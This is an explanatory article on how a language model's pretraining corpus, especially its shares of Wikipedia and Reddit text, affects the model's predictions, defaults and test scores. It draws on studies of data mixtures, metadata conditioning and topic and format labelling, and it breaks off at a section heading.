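# Does It Matter Whether a Language Model Learns from Wikipedia or Reddit? How Training Data Shapes Models

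## Language model training and the part played by Wikipedia and Reddit

A language model is a computer program that estimates which words are likely to follow a piece of text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on language models. Developers train a model on a very large body of writing, called a corpus, adjusting the model until it predicts that writing well. Many corpora include text from Wikipedia, an encyclopedia written by volunteers, and Reddit, a network of discussion forums. The writing on the two sites is so different that how much a model learns from each might affect how it turns out.

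### From text to model

Before training, a program called a tokenizer splits the text into tokens, which can be whole common words, fragments of rarer words, or punctuation marks. OpenAI's GPT-2 model, announced in February 2019, has a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens (Radford, Wu and colleagues, *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*). At each position in a text, the model gives every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next, based on the tokens before it. Its task is to "predict the next word" (OpenAI, *Better language models and their implications*, 2019).

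Suppose the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". A model might give "Canberra" a probability of 1/2 and "Sydney" 1/8, and spread the remainder over thousands of other tokens. If the text goes on with "Canberra", the model's surprise is $-\log_2(1/2)$, or 1 bit. If it goes on with "Sydney", the surprise is 3 bits. The average surprise over all $N$ tokens of a text is the cross-entropy loss:

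$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log_2 p(s_i \mid s_1,\dots,s_{i-1})$$

Here $s_i$ is the token at position $i$, and lower is better. (Many papers use natural logarithms, which give nats instead of bits. Others report perplexity, which is $2^L$ for a loss in bits. A loss of 2 bits is a perplexity of 4, the same uncertainty as an even choice among four tokens.)

Training computes this loss on a batch of text, slightly adjusts the model's parameters (the numbers inside it, 1.5 billion of them in GPT-2) to lower the loss, and moves on to the next batch. The procedure doesn't check whether a sentence is true. If an encyclopedia article continues with "Canberra", training raises the probability of "Canberra" after the preceding words, and if a forum comment continues with "not Sydney, apparently", training raises the probability of "not" in the same way.

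This first and largest stage, pretraining, produces a base model, which continues whatever text it is given. It may follow a question with an answer or with more questions, because its corpus also contains lists of questions. In post-training, developers then turn the base model into an assistant by training it on example conversations and rewarding it for responses that human raters or automatic checks prefer. Wikipedia and Reddit are used mainly in pretraining.

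### Articles and threads

A Wikipedia article has many authors and no identifiable speaker. Under the site's rules, editors should keep a neutral point of view and back claims with published sources, and later editors rewrite earlier editors' work. *Wikipedia at 25* (Seets, Lieb and Smith, 2026) reports that the site received an average of 5.7 edits a second in 2024. Approved bots made nearly 40% of those edits, doing chores such as updating statistics and countering vandalism.

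A Reddit thread begins when a user posts a submission to a subreddit, a forum on a single theme. Other users comment on the submission or reply to comments, forming a tree. Each comment has one author, usually under a pseudonym, who often writes in the first person and answers a particular person. Nobody merges the disagreements into a single account. Readers vote submissions and comments up or down, and the score is the number of upvotes minus the number of downvotes. Steve Huffman, Reddit's chief executive, told the New York Times that some of the content consists of things people would "only ever say in therapy, or A.A., or never at all", as reported by Fortune (2023).

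English Wikipedia had about 7 million articles and over 5 billion words in December 2025, according to Seets and colleagues. Reddit reported more than 25 billion posts and comments in over 100,000 active communities at the end of March 2026. These totals are hard to compare because a post can be a single word or a long essay. Soldaini, Kinney and colleagues (2024) built Dolma, an open English corpus of three trillion tokens, and counted both sources in the same units after cleaning them. Reddit came to 72 billion words (89 billion tokens), while Wikipedia and its sister site Wikibooks together came to 3.7 billion words (4.3 billion tokens). Reddit was about twenty times larger, but it supplied only 2.9% of Dolma's tokens. Wikipedia and Wikibooks supplied 0.14%, and 81% came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages.

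The cleaning also changed what kind of Reddit text went into the corpus. Soldaini and colleagues dropped comments under 500 characters, submissions under 400, comments with fewer than three votes, posts whose authors had labelled them "over 18", and everything from a list of 26,123 banned or adult subreddits. The length limits removed exchanges of one-liners. Based on the corpus totals, the remaining Reddit documents average about 190 words, compared with about 600 for the encyclopedic ones.

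Dolma also splits Reddit threads into separate submissions and comments. Its team chose this format after an ablation, an experiment that trains a model again with one ingredient changed and everything else held fixed. They tried making each submission and comment its own document, joining comments into dialogues, and keeping whole threads in one piece. Separate documents gave the best test results with models of 1.2 billion parameters, possibly, the team suggests, because the formatting that joins a thread together is artificial. A model trained on Dolma therefore gets Reddit comments without the remarks they were answering.

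### How the shares have changed

The sources in a corpus, together with the share each has in training, make up its mixture. A source's share in training can exceed its share of the collected text, because developers can run a small source through more than once. Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023), in *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, tabulated the mixtures of 17 well-known models before running experiments of their own on removing sources. Seven of those models, in percent:

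| Model (developer) | Wikipedia | Web pages | Books | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT (Google) | 76 | – | 24 | – |
| GPT-2 (OpenAI) | – | 100 | – | – |
| GPT-3 (OpenAI) | 3 | 82 | 16 | – |
| GLaM (Google) | 6 | 46 | 20 | 28 |
| LaMDA (Google) | 13 | 24 | – | 50 |
| PaLM (Google) | 4 | 28 | 13 | 50 |
| LLaMA (Meta) | 4.5 | 82 | 4.5 | 2 |

In rows that add up to well under 100, the rest is code and academic text. BERT (2018) is a slightly different kind of model that learns to fill in blanked-out words instead of predicting the next one.

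Wikipedia's share of the training mixture fell from three quarters to a few percent even as the encyclopedia grew, because corpora grew much faster. GPT-2's corpus was 40 gigabytes of text, while Dolma is over 11,000 gigabytes, of which Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 16. An encyclopedia of that size could have dominated an early corpus, but it can only be a small fraction of a recent one unless developers repeat it many times.

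The dialogue column has no such trend. PaLM and LLaMA came out within about a year of each other, but dialogue made up half of PaLM's mixture and only 2% of LLaMA's. The column also doesn't measure Reddit specifically, because Longpre and colleagues count forums, social media and conversations of every kind as dialogue. LLaMA's 2% probably contains no Reddit portion, since Soldaini and colleagues mention Reddit among the sources that RedPajama, an open reproduction of LLaMA's corpus, did not pursue.

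The Wikipedia figures have a different weakness, which is that they count only the text that developers added as Wikipedia. General web crawls also contain Wikipedia pages, and Longpre and colleagues mention that this is true of C4, a widely used filtered crawl. So a listed share of 3% is closer to a minimum than to a full count.

### Reddit votes as a guide to other pages

GPT-2's row in the table has no Wikipedia and no dialogue, yet Reddit shaped that model's corpus more than any other site did. OpenAI wanted a large and varied collection of web pages. Common Crawl was the obvious source, but Radford and colleagues found too much of its text unintelligible, and paying people to filter it would have cost too much. They used Reddit users' votes as a filter instead, taking the text of every page behind an outbound link that had received at least 3 karma (Reddit's points from votes). The score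 was a rough sign that other users had found a page "interesting, educational, or just funny".

This produced 45 million links. The team left out links from after December 2017, removed duplicates and cleaned the data, which left slightly over 8 million documents. They named this corpus WebText. OpenAI did not publish it, but the method is simple enough to copy. The documentation of OpenWebText2, a later corpus built the same way, describes an independent reproduction that also came to 40 gigabytes and about 8 million documents.

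The team collected the linked pages but not the Reddit discussion of them. A news article, for example, could enter WebText because several Reddit users liked it. The tastes of Reddit's users in 2017 and before therefore determined which journalists, bloggers and hobbyists GPT-2 learned from, but it doesn't follow that GPT-2 learned to write like a Reddit user.

Radford and colleagues also removed every Wikipedia page from WebText, because many test datasets draw on Wikipedia and scores are hard to interpret when a model has already trained on the test material. GPT-2 still predicted Wikipedia text well. On WikiText-2, a standard test made from Wikipedia articles, it reached a perplexity of 18.34, where the previous best result was 39.14. The comparison is uneven, because WikiText-2 comes with only 1 to 2 million tokens of training text and GPT-2 had 40 gigabytes. But the result shows that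 a model can predict text from a source left out of its training data.

Developers have also used Wikipedia to choose other web pages for training. LLaMA's developers filtered web pages by treating the ones Wikipedia cites as examples of good text, and OpenAI treated both Wikipedia and WebText the same way for GPT-3, as Longpre and colleagues record.

### What developers disclose, and who can get the data

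The table of mixtures stops in 2023, and nobody outside the companies could extend it to most of today's leading models. Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, scored the documentation of 41 releases from 17 model families, published up to August 2026, against 24 yes-or-no criteria about pretraining. They took the criteria from the Foundation Model Transparency Index, a recurring assessment of AI developers. The average score was 8.9 out of 24. The documentation of 37 releases stated the size of the corpus, but only three releases had documentation that stated which domains the text came from. None of those three was among the 27 releases whose developers share the finished parameters but give little access to the training data and code.

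Documentation has not improved steadily over time either. Meta's report on the first Llama model named its sources and gave a percentage for each, which made LLaMA's row in the table possible. Later Llama reports give broader descriptions, or proportions for whole categories of text. The Chinese developer DeepSeek scored 6 on each of its first three releases in the sample, then 5, 4 and 3 on later ones. Because each criterion sets a fixed requirement, a developer that misses one may still have published something useful.

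Islam and Zaman looked only at models that outsiders can download, which leaves out the main models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. The evidence on closed models is older and comes from Soldaini and colleagues, who wrote in 2024 that the companies behind GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Claude disclosed little or nothing about their corpora, including their size. This is a large part of why researchers who want to know what a source contributes train their own smaller models on open corpora whose contents they can list.

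Reddit data has also become harder to get. In April 2023, Reddit announced that it would start charging for access to its data interface, with the new rules to take effect on 19 June. Google and OpenAI had both acknowledged training on Reddit data before the announcement, Fortune reported. The updated terms required developers to get Reddit's approval before training language models on its content, according to Search Engine Journal's *Reddit Follows Twitter's Lead, Announces Paid Access To Data API* (2023). Huffman said Reddit did not need to give the value of its data to some of the world's largest companies for free. Platformer's *Reddit goes dark* lists Pushshift among the services that relied on the interface. Pushshift collected and stored Reddit posts for researchers and moderators. It was the source of Dolma's Reddit text, which ends in March 2023, the month before the announcement.

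Companies can still get Reddit's data by paying for it. Reddit's "other revenue", mostly from data licences, was $36 million in the last quarter of 2025, according to PPC Land. Wikipedia publishes its text under a Creative Commons licence, in files that anyone can download. An open corpus can therefore combine this year's Wikipedia with Reddit data that is several years old, while a company with a Reddit licence may be training on current data from both.

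### Training text and search results

Many chatbots can also draw on Wikipedia and Reddit after training, by searching the web. When a user asks a question, the software around the model sends a query to a search engine, fetches some pages and adds their text to the model's input. The model then uses this text to write its answer, and its parameters don't change.

A link to a Reddit thread under a chatbot's answer is therefore evidence of what the search returned, not of what was in the training corpus. A model pretrained without any Reddit text could cite Reddit in every answer, and a model whose pretraining data was half forum posts could never link to one if search was switched off. Rankings of the sites that chatbots cite most often reflect the search step, so they cannot replace missing documentation of the training data.

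Seets and colleagues report that web crawlers, AI bots and other automated visitors viewed Wikipedia pages more than 88 billion times in 2025. That total does not separate crawlers gathering text for a future training corpus from chatbots looking something up for a user.

Asking a chatbot is not a reliable way to find out what it was trained on. When Search Engine Journal tried it in April 2023, Google's Bard could not confirm whether its training data included Reddit, and ChatGPT could not list its sources. Ordinary pretraining changes a model's parameters slightly with each batch of text, and the parameters don't record which page caused which change.

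## What it means for a model to depend on its training data

Comparing models trained on different corpora needs care, because two models trained on the same text also differ. Each training run starts from random parameter values and goes through the text in a random order. A number called the seed determines both.

### A definition of dependence

Let $A$ be a training procedure, with the design and size of the model and the amount of training all fixed. It takes a corpus $D$ and a seed $s$ and yields a model, $A(D,s)$. Let $f$ be any property of a model that a number can express, such as its score on a test. Then $f$ depends on the choice between two corpora $D$ and $D'$ if its average over seeds changes:

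$$\mathbb{E}_s\big[f(A(D,s))\big] \neq \mathbb{E}_s\big[f(A(D',s))\big]$$

Researchers can afford only a few seeds, so in practice the measured gap has to be larger than seeds alone would produce. If scores vary between seeds with standard deviation $\sigma$, and each corpus gets $n$ runs, chance typically produces a gap of about $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$. (For a yes-or-no property, the average is the share of runs that have it.)

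The claim that a model depends on its data is incomplete until somebody specifies $f$. It could stand for any of these:

- predictions: the probabilities a model gives to the next token, often summed up as its loss on some text
- facts: which statements about the world it gets right, such as the capital of Australia
- skills: which tasks it can do when asked, such as summarizing an argument
- dispositions: what it tends to do by default, including its tone and the opinions it expresses
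- representations: the patterns of internal activity by which it encodes an input or a concept

*DataDecide* (Magnusson, Tai and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment very close to this definition. It trained 1,050 models, using 25 corpora, 14 model sizes and three seeds for each combination. Two of the corpora are Dolma with its Reddit portion and Dolma without it. At the largest size, a billion parameters, the standard deviation between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points on most tests for some corpora. With that much variation and three runs per corpus, the average scores for two corpora would typically differ by around 1.6 points by chance. If removing a source lowers a model's score on such a test by one point, three seeds are too few to show it.

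Loss varies much less than test scores between training runs that differ only in seed. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the losses of five small models trained this way had a standard deviation of about 0.008. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), accuracy on many benchmarks varied greatly across eight seeds, while perplexity on a Wikipedia test stayed relatively stable. Fixing the order of the data did not remove the variation. These models had 1.3 billion parameters and trained on 100 billion tokens. A single run can even show an effect in the wrong direction. *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining* (2026) describes models that trained on artificial languages before natural ones, with three runs of each setup. For some setups, the extra stage helped in one run and hurt in another.

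The training corpus has a clear effect on a model's loss. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs on the Line*, plotted models' loss on one body of text against their loss on another, using over 6,000 saved models. Models trained on the same corpus with different seeds fell on the same curve. Changing the corpus moved them to a different curve, while changing the model's size or even its basic architecture had little effect on the curve. Kim, Chung and colleagues (2026), in *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data*, trained models on five random subsets of each of three web corpora, and models trained on subsets of the same corpus had similar test scores.

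### Why some dependence is guaranteed

For predictions, a degree of dependence follows from the training objective. Take one fixed context. Let $p(x)$ be how often token $x$ comes next in the text, and $q(x)$ the probability the model gives it. The average loss is $-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 q(x)$. Adding and subtracting $\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)$ splits it in two:

$$L = \underbrace{-\sum_x p(x)\log_2 p(x)}_{H(p)} + \underbrace{\sum_x p(x)\log_2\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}}_{D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,q)}$$

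The first term is the entropy of the text, the surprise that remains even for a perfect predictor because writers don't always continue a sentence in the same way. It doesn't contain $q$, so training can't reduce it. The second term is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between text and model, the extra surprise caused by errors in the model's probabilities. It is never negative, and it is zero only when $q$ equals $p$, because $\ln t \le t-1$ with equality only at $t=1$. Averaging over contexts gives the same split for a whole corpus.

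So training that lowers the loss moves $q$ towards $p$, which is a property of the corpus. If the continuations of a context have different frequencies in two corpora, no single $q$ can minimize the loss on both. Two models that each get close enough to the minimum on their own corpus must therefore make different predictions for that context.

However, the guarantee applies only to contexts where the corpora differ, and it doesn't cover facts, skills, dispositions or representations. For example, one model might give "Canberra" a probability of 0.9 and another 0.6, but both would give the right capital of Australia as their most likely answer. Experiments are needed to find out which properties change and by how much.

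### A two-word example

Suppose that only two words can follow "The film is". Wikipedia continues with "a" 80% of the time (as in "a 1994 drama") and with "great" 20% of the time. On Reddit the figures are 30% and 70%. The numbers are invented, but they make the losses easy to work out:

| Model | Probability of "a" | Loss on Wikipedia (bits) | Loss on Reddit (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect Wikipedia model | 0.80 | 0.722 | 1.722 |
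| Perfect Reddit model | 0.30 | 1.492 | 0.881 |
| Trained on both equally, no clue to the source | 0.55 | 0.920 | 1.065 |
| Trained on both equally, context makes the right source 95% likely | 0.775 or 0.325 | 0.725 | 0.883 |

The perfect Reddit model has a loss of 1.49 bits on Wikipedia text, against a minimum of 0.72. The difference of 0.77 bits is the KL divergence, the extra loss from learning from the wrong source. If nothing in the text indicates its source, a model trained on an equal mixture does best by averaging the two sources' probabilities, which gives "a" a probability of 0.55. Its loss on Wikipedia is then 0.92 bits, so mixing removes most of the extra loss. If the preceding text makes Wikipedia 95% likely, the loss falls to 0.725 bits, close to the minimum.

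A model within 0.05 bits of the minimum on Wikipedia must give "a" a probability of at least 0.68, while a model equally close to the minimum on Reddit can give it at most 0.43. The two probabilities must therefore differ by at least 0.25.

Real corpora behave in a similar way. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained small models on seven filtered web corpora, one model per corpus, and an eighth on an equal mixture with the same total amount of text. On every corpus, the model trained only on that corpus predicted best and the mixture model came second. On DCLM-Baseline, for example, the model trained only on that corpus had a perplexity of 32.3, the mixture model 33.4, and a model trained on C4 54.8. Training on C4 instead of DCLM-Baseline therefore raised the loss by 0.76 bits per token, while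 training on the mixture raised it by only 0.05, even though only a seventh of the mixture was DCLM-Baseline text. DCLM-Baseline is a favourable case for the mixture model, because its documents have blank lines between sentences that make them easy to identify. On FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational pages, training on the mixture raised the loss by about 0.16 bits per token.

### What the mixture sets

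Ordinary training text has no label for its source. The best prediction of the next token $x$ after a context $c$ is then a weighted average over the sources it might have come from:

$$p(x\mid c)=\sum_{\text{source}} p(\text{source}\mid c)\;p(x\mid c,\text{source})$$

In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) write this formula with two sources, Wikipedia and Reddit. They point out that the first factor "belongs to whoever writes the context". A few Reddit-like sentences in the context could raise the weight on Reddit and put the model into what they call "Reddit mode". The formula describes ideal predictions, and a model can approximate them without containing a separate part for each source.

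The shares in the training mixture enter only through the first factor. By Bayes' rule,

$$\frac{p(\text{Wikipedia}\mid c)}{p(\text{Reddit}\mid c)}=\frac{p(\text{Wikipedia})}{p(\text{Reddit})}\times\frac{p(c\mid\text{Wikipedia})}{p(c\mid\text{Reddit})}$$

Suppose Reddit supplies twenty times as much text as Wikipedia, as it does in Dolma, and each word of the context is twice as likely in a Wikipedia article as in a Reddit post. Ten words of context are then $2^{10}$, or 1,024, times as likely in a Wikipedia article. This makes the odds about 51 to 1 that the text comes from Wikipedia, a probability of 98%. If the two sources supplied equal amounts of text, the probability would be 99.9%. Four or five words of context are enough to offset Reddit's twenty-fold advantage, since $\log_2 20$ is 4.3.

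A large enough model trained on both sources can therefore learn to write like either. The proportions of the mixture mainly affect its default behaviour, which is what it does when the context doesn't make the source clear. Its reachable behaviour is everything it can be prompted to do. Halving Reddit's share should change the default noticeably, but an ideal model would still write a convincing Reddit comment when given the opening of a Reddit thread.

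Experiments with nearly empty prompts support the first half of this claim. Mansour and Heckel prompted two models whose training mixtures were known with a single random token, and generated 2,048 passages from each. A classifier trained on the original sources then sorted the passages by source. For most sources, the proportion of passages was close to the source's share of the training mixture. *LLMSurgeon* (Luo, Cui and colleagues, 2026) used the same approach with neutral prompts and corrected for the classifier's known errors. Its estimated mixture overlapped with the documented one by 94% for OLMo-1B, which was trained on Dolma, and by 95% for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA.

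Those figures overstate how accurate the estimates are for small sources. Web pages made up 81% of OLMo-1B's documented mixture, so getting that one share roughly right accounts for most of the overlap. Wikipedia's documented share was 0.1%, but the estimate was 2%. For OLMo-3, a later model in the series, the documented share was 0.04% and the estimate was 8.3%. These models may write encyclopedic prose far more often than Wikipedia's share would suggest, the web pages may contain copies of Wikipedia, or the classifier may mistake other text for Wikipedia, and the estimates can't distinguish between these explanations.

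The wording of the prompt matters too, as the formula predicts. When Luo and colleagues replaced the neutral prompts with expository ones, the overlap for OLMo-1B fell from 94% to 23%.

These are all base models. Mansour and Heckel found that assistants respond to a single token with something like an offer of help. Post-training changes an assistant's default style, so that style is poor evidence about its pretraining mixture.

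### Capacity, data and clues

The argument that a model can keep both sources rests on three assumptions, each of which sometimes fails: the model has enough parameters, it has seen enough of each source, and the context contains readable clues.

When parameters are scarce, the mixture affects more than the default. Training minimizes the average loss, in which each source counts in proportion to its share. Wikipedia and Wikibooks make up 0.14% of Dolma, so improving predictions on them by a full bit per token lowers the average by only 0.0014 bits. A model without room for everything will do better on the loss by spending its parameters on larger sources. (Facts are a demanding case, because a model can store only a limited number of them.)

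*Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) measures the KL divergence between models trained on the same corpus with different seeds, at sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Early in training, the models learn overall word frequencies and agree closely. Their predictions then diverge as they start to use context, although each model's loss keeps falling. The larger models slowly converge again, but the smallest never do. A very small model's predictions therefore depend partly on the seed, even when the corpus is fixed. All of these models are tiny by current standards, so the result is weak evidence about how much disagreement remains between large ones.

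Fehlauer and colleagues also found that, on infrequent words, the models ended training further apart than they had started. Nouns, verbs and adjectives were less stable than function words such as "the" and "of". Scarce data might also make the effect of a small source unstable, since the source supplies few examples of whatever is peculiar to it. This is an extrapolation, because the experiment measured the frequency of words, not the size of sources.

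The extra loss from lacking clues about a text's source can be expressed exactly. Castillo and colleagues write the lowest possible loss as $H(Y\mid C)$ without a source label and $H(Y\mid C,F)$ with one, where $Y$ is the coming text, $C$ the context and $F$ the label. The difference is the information about the coming text that the label adds to the context. In the film example, with equal shares and no other context, the lowest possible average loss is 0.99 bits without the label and 0.80 bits with it, so the label reduces the loss by 0.19 bits. After several paragraphs of an encyclopedia article, the label would reduce it by almost nothing.

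Text gives more clues to its source when the sources are different kinds of writing. A classifier that Mansour and Heckel trained could tell six sources apart, including Wikipedia, computer code and scientific papers, with 98% accuracy. Accuracy was 75% on three similar web corpora, where guessing would give 33%. C4 and Common Crawl are even more alike, because C4 is drawn from Common Crawl. When Luo and colleagues tried to estimate those two shares separately for LLaMA, the overlap fell from 95% to 42%. Reddit was not among the six sources, but a paragraph from a forum thread is probably easy to tell from an encyclopedia paragraph. The one-line questions that people often give chatbots are harder to trace to a source.

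### Labelling text with its source

Developers can also write the source at the top of each training document, a method called metadata conditioning. In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) trained a model of 1.6 billion parameters on text that began with a code for its origin, such as Wikipedia or one of 45 subreddits. The model then continued the same opening words differently depending on the code. Given "My neighbor is" and the code "Relationships", it called the neighbour a jerk and asked what to do. With the code "Legal", it wrote that the neighbour was threatening to sue over the use of a pool.

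Keskar and colleagues could also use Bayes' rule to find which codes best fitted a given sentence. The top match for "My landlord is suing me for unpaid rent" was a legal advice subreddit. The method was fragile on short texts. Removing the full stop from "Global warming is a lie." changed the top match from a subreddit for unpopular opinions to one for simple explanations.

Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025), in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, applied the idea to ordinary web corpora. They labelled each document by putting its web domain, such as en.wikipedia.org, before its text for the first 90% of training, and left the labels out for the last 10%. The unlabelled stretch was necessary because a model trained only on labelled text averaged 50.3% on ten tests when given no label, compared with 55.7% for a model trained the standard way.

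With both stages, a model of 1.6 billion parameters averaged 56.7%, the same as a standard model trained on 50% more text. Each setting was run only once, so a one-point gain would be weak evidence by itself. But the gain recurred at four model sizes and with three corpora, so luck is an unlikely explanation. The labels did not lower the loss on unlabelled text.

Naming a source in the prompt then changed the model's output without changing its parameters. Gao and colleagues sampled 4,096 passages from each model, with and without en.wikipedia.org at the start, and scored them with a program that detects toxic language. The Wikipedia address made the output less toxic even in the standard model, which was trained without labels, though the effect was larger in the labelled model. On a test of everyday knowledge, the labelled model scored 54.7% with no address, 53.6% with the address of 4chan,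 a forum notorious for offensive posts, and 60.9% with that of a trivia site. Most of that 7.3-point range comes from the trivia site's address raising the score, by prompting correct answers that the model could already produce but didn't by default.

Labels can also make a model worse at using clues in the text itself. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) tested this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using artificial languages where they knew which of 32 grammars had produced each text. For the models trained with labels, half of the texts carried labels identifying some or all of the grammar's rules. The researchers then gave each model the beginning of an unlabelled text and checked whether it completed the text grammatically. Given five tokens, a model trained without labels succeeded 81% of the time, and one trained with full labels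 never did. Given 25 tokens, they succeeded 82% and 83% of the time, and models trained with partial labels did slightly better, at 88%.

Higuchi and colleagues explain this as a trade-off. Labels make it easier to learn how each grammar works, but they remove some of the pressure to work out which grammar is in use. They attribute the models' equal loss on unlabelled text to these two effects cancelling out. That is a little hard to accept, since the losses were nearly identical at every position they checked, including the early ones where the labelled models failed badly. Whatever the explanation, the labelled models clearly failed on short prompts, which shows that models with equal loss can differ greatly in skill.

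Large models have since been trained on labelled text. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) describes an open model whose developers put the content type, language, domain and source at the start of each training text. *MAPLE* (2026) reports a modest but consistent benefit from keeping such information in news text, where the right answer to a question can depend on the country.

A label as broad as "Wikipedia" or "Reddit" may not be enough to speed up training. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model trained on 60 billion tokens of documents labelled with their web addresses matched standard training on 100 billion tokens, while quality scores and broad topic labels made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) also found that only fine-grained labels help. The name in the label seems not to matter, because the gain was just as large when Gao and colleagues replaced each web domain with a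 random string. The labels helped by showing which documents belong together. Short topic descriptions written by another model, such as "technology leader biography", worked almost as well, although they group documents by subject instead of source.

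## Whether the source matters, or the topic, form and quality that come with it

In the labelling experiments, a short description of a document's topic helped training almost as much as its web address did. The same topic comes up on thousands of sites, so the site itself may matter less than the properties its pages tend to share. "Wikipedia" and "Reddit" each name a bundle of such properties:

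- topic: Wikipedia has articles on beetles, minor rivers and Roman consuls, while much of Reddit is about games, relationships and everyday problems
- genre and register: articles are impersonal exposition, while comments are informal replies
- density of facts: most sentences in an article give a name, date or place, while many comments give none
- authorship: an article has many authors, a comment only one
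- length: articles are usually much longer than comments
- amount and copies: Reddit supplies more text, but a corpus can contain the same Wikipedia article several times
- cleaning: developers can filter Reddit comments by votes, but not Wikipedia articles

A developer who trains one model on Wikipedia and another on Reddit changes the topic, form and quality of the text along with its source. Suppose the Wikipedia model answers more geography questions. Its corpus may have covered more places, stated facts about them more plainly, or repeated those facts more often, and the developer can't tell from the comparison which explanation is right. Giving both models the same number of tokens removes only the difference in amount. Removing one source from a mixture and retraining has the same limitation.

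The properties don't always go together, though. Wikipedia has talk pages, where editors argue about an article in signed comments, and some subreddits expect long answers that cite published work. With enough text of this kind, a researcher could vary one property and hold others fixed.

### Sorting web pages by topic and format

Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) did this with ordinary web pages in *Organize the Web*. They defined 24 topics, such as health, games and religion, and 24 formats, such as tutorials, product pages and personal blogs. They used Llama-3.1-405B, a large model from Meta, to label about 100,000 pages by topic and format, and trained two small classifiers to imitate it. They then used the classifiers to label 200 billion tokens of Common Crawl text.

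In their definitions, Reddit is an example of a comment section and Wikipedia of a knowledge article, defined as neutral, objective text on a moderated platform or from a reputable source. "Format" therefore covers some differences in authorship as well as style.

The two labels turned out to be nearly independent. If $T$ is a page's topic and $F$ its format, the mutual information $I(T;F)$ is the number of bits that one label gives about the other. Dividing it by the average of the two entropies puts it on a scale from 0, where the labels are independent, to 1, where each determines the other:

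$$\mathrm{NMI}=\frac{2\,I(T;F)}{H(T)+H(F)}\approx 0.10$$

Most topics therefore come in many formats, and a developer can increase the share of one format without changing the topics much. (The large model saw each page's web address as well as its text, so a label could partly reflect the site. But a classifier that saw only the text still agreed with 89% of the large model's confident format labels, compared with 92% for one that also saw the address.)

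To find out which topics and formats help, Wettig and colleagues trained 512 models of 50 million parameters on randomly chosen mixtures, then used the results to predict the best mixture for each of two tests. MMLU asks four-option exam questions on subjects such as law and chemistry, so guessing scores about 25%. HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a description of an everyday scene. The researchers also labelled the pages kept by two quality filters, programs that score web pages and discard the low-scoring ones. The shares of the two formats, in percent:

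| Selection of pages | Knowledge articles | Comment sections |
|---|---|---|
| Original corpus | 3.6 | 8.3 |
| Predicted best for MMLU | 6.8 | 8.7 |
| Predicted best for HellaSwag | 2.5 | 4.8 |
| Kept by the FineWeb-Edu filter | 15.2 | 4.4 |
| Kept by the DCLM filter | 6.9 | 12.4 |

How useful Wikipedia's or Reddit's format is depends on the purpose. For MMLU, the predicted mixture has nearly twice the original share of knowledge articles and about the same share of comment sections. For HellaSwag, both shares shrink, and tutorials grow from 3.6% to 20.2%. The share of science and technology grows more than sixfold for MMLU and falls by almost half for HellaSwag.

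Wettig and colleagues checked such predictions with models of 1.4 billion parameters, using mixtures chosen for both tests together. The average over nine tests rose from 51.6% to 53.7% when they adjusted the topics, 53.4% for the formats, and 54.6% for both. Scores vary too much between seeds to rank topic against format, but the larger gain from adjusting both suggests that each contributes.

The FineWeb-Edu filter keeps pages that a small model rates as educational, which quadruples the share of knowledge articles and halves that of comment sections. The DCLM filter increases both. To test how much of each filter's benefit comes from changing the mix of topics and formats, Wettig and colleagues trained models on random pages chosen to match the mix that each filter produces. These models achieved 84% of the FineWeb-Edu filter's gain in average score, but only 35% of the DCLM filter's.

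The full gains were only 2.6 and 3.5 points, so these percentages are rough. Much of the FineWeb-Edu filter's benefit seems to come from favouring certain topics and formats, while the DCLM filter's benefit seems to depend more on which pages it picks within each topic and format. Two pages with the same topic and format can differ in their spelling mistakes and factual errors, for example.

### Wikipedia as threads, Reddit as articles

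Sorting can't fully separate form from content, because a comment about physics rarely contains the same facts as an encyclopedia article about physics. A cleaner experiment would change the form and keep the content. Researchers could rewrite every Wikipedia article as a Reddit thread, with the same facts spread over questions, answers and jokes, and every Reddit thread as an encyclopedia article. They could then train a model on each of the four corpora, two original and two rewritten, and test whether the model trained on the rewritten Wikipedia is more like the original Wikipedia model or the original Reddit model.

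Let $f_{WR}$ be the average of some property $f$ over models trained on Wikipedia's content in Reddit's form. Define $f_{WW}$, $f_{RW}$ and $f_{RR}$ in the same way, with the content first and the form second. The average effects of content and form are then

$$C=\tfrac12\big[(f_{WW}+f_{WR})-(f_{RW}+f_{RR})\big],\qquad F=\tfrac12\big[(f_{WW}+f_{RW})-(f_{WR}+f_{RR})\big]$$

and adding them gives

$$C+F=f_{WW}-f_{RR}$$

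The right-hand side is the ordinary comparison between a Wikipedia model and a Reddit model, which measures only the sum of the effects. If Wikipedia's content raises a score by 5 points and its form lowers it by 5, the two models score the same even though content and form both matter.

The answer probably depends on $f$. Knowledge of capitals and dates should depend on the content, since the rewritten threads contain the same facts. Default tone should depend on the form, and so should much of a model's skill at predicting real forum text. Test scores are harder to guess, because each test has its own topic and form.

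Rewriting a Reddit thread as an encyclopedia article would lose some of its content. A thread where tenants describe fights with their landlords, for example, is largely personal testimony, which an encyclopedia would report at second hand or leave out. To rewrite an encyclopedia article as a thread, the writer would have to add people, motives and disagreements that were in neither source.

### Choosing web pages that resemble a source

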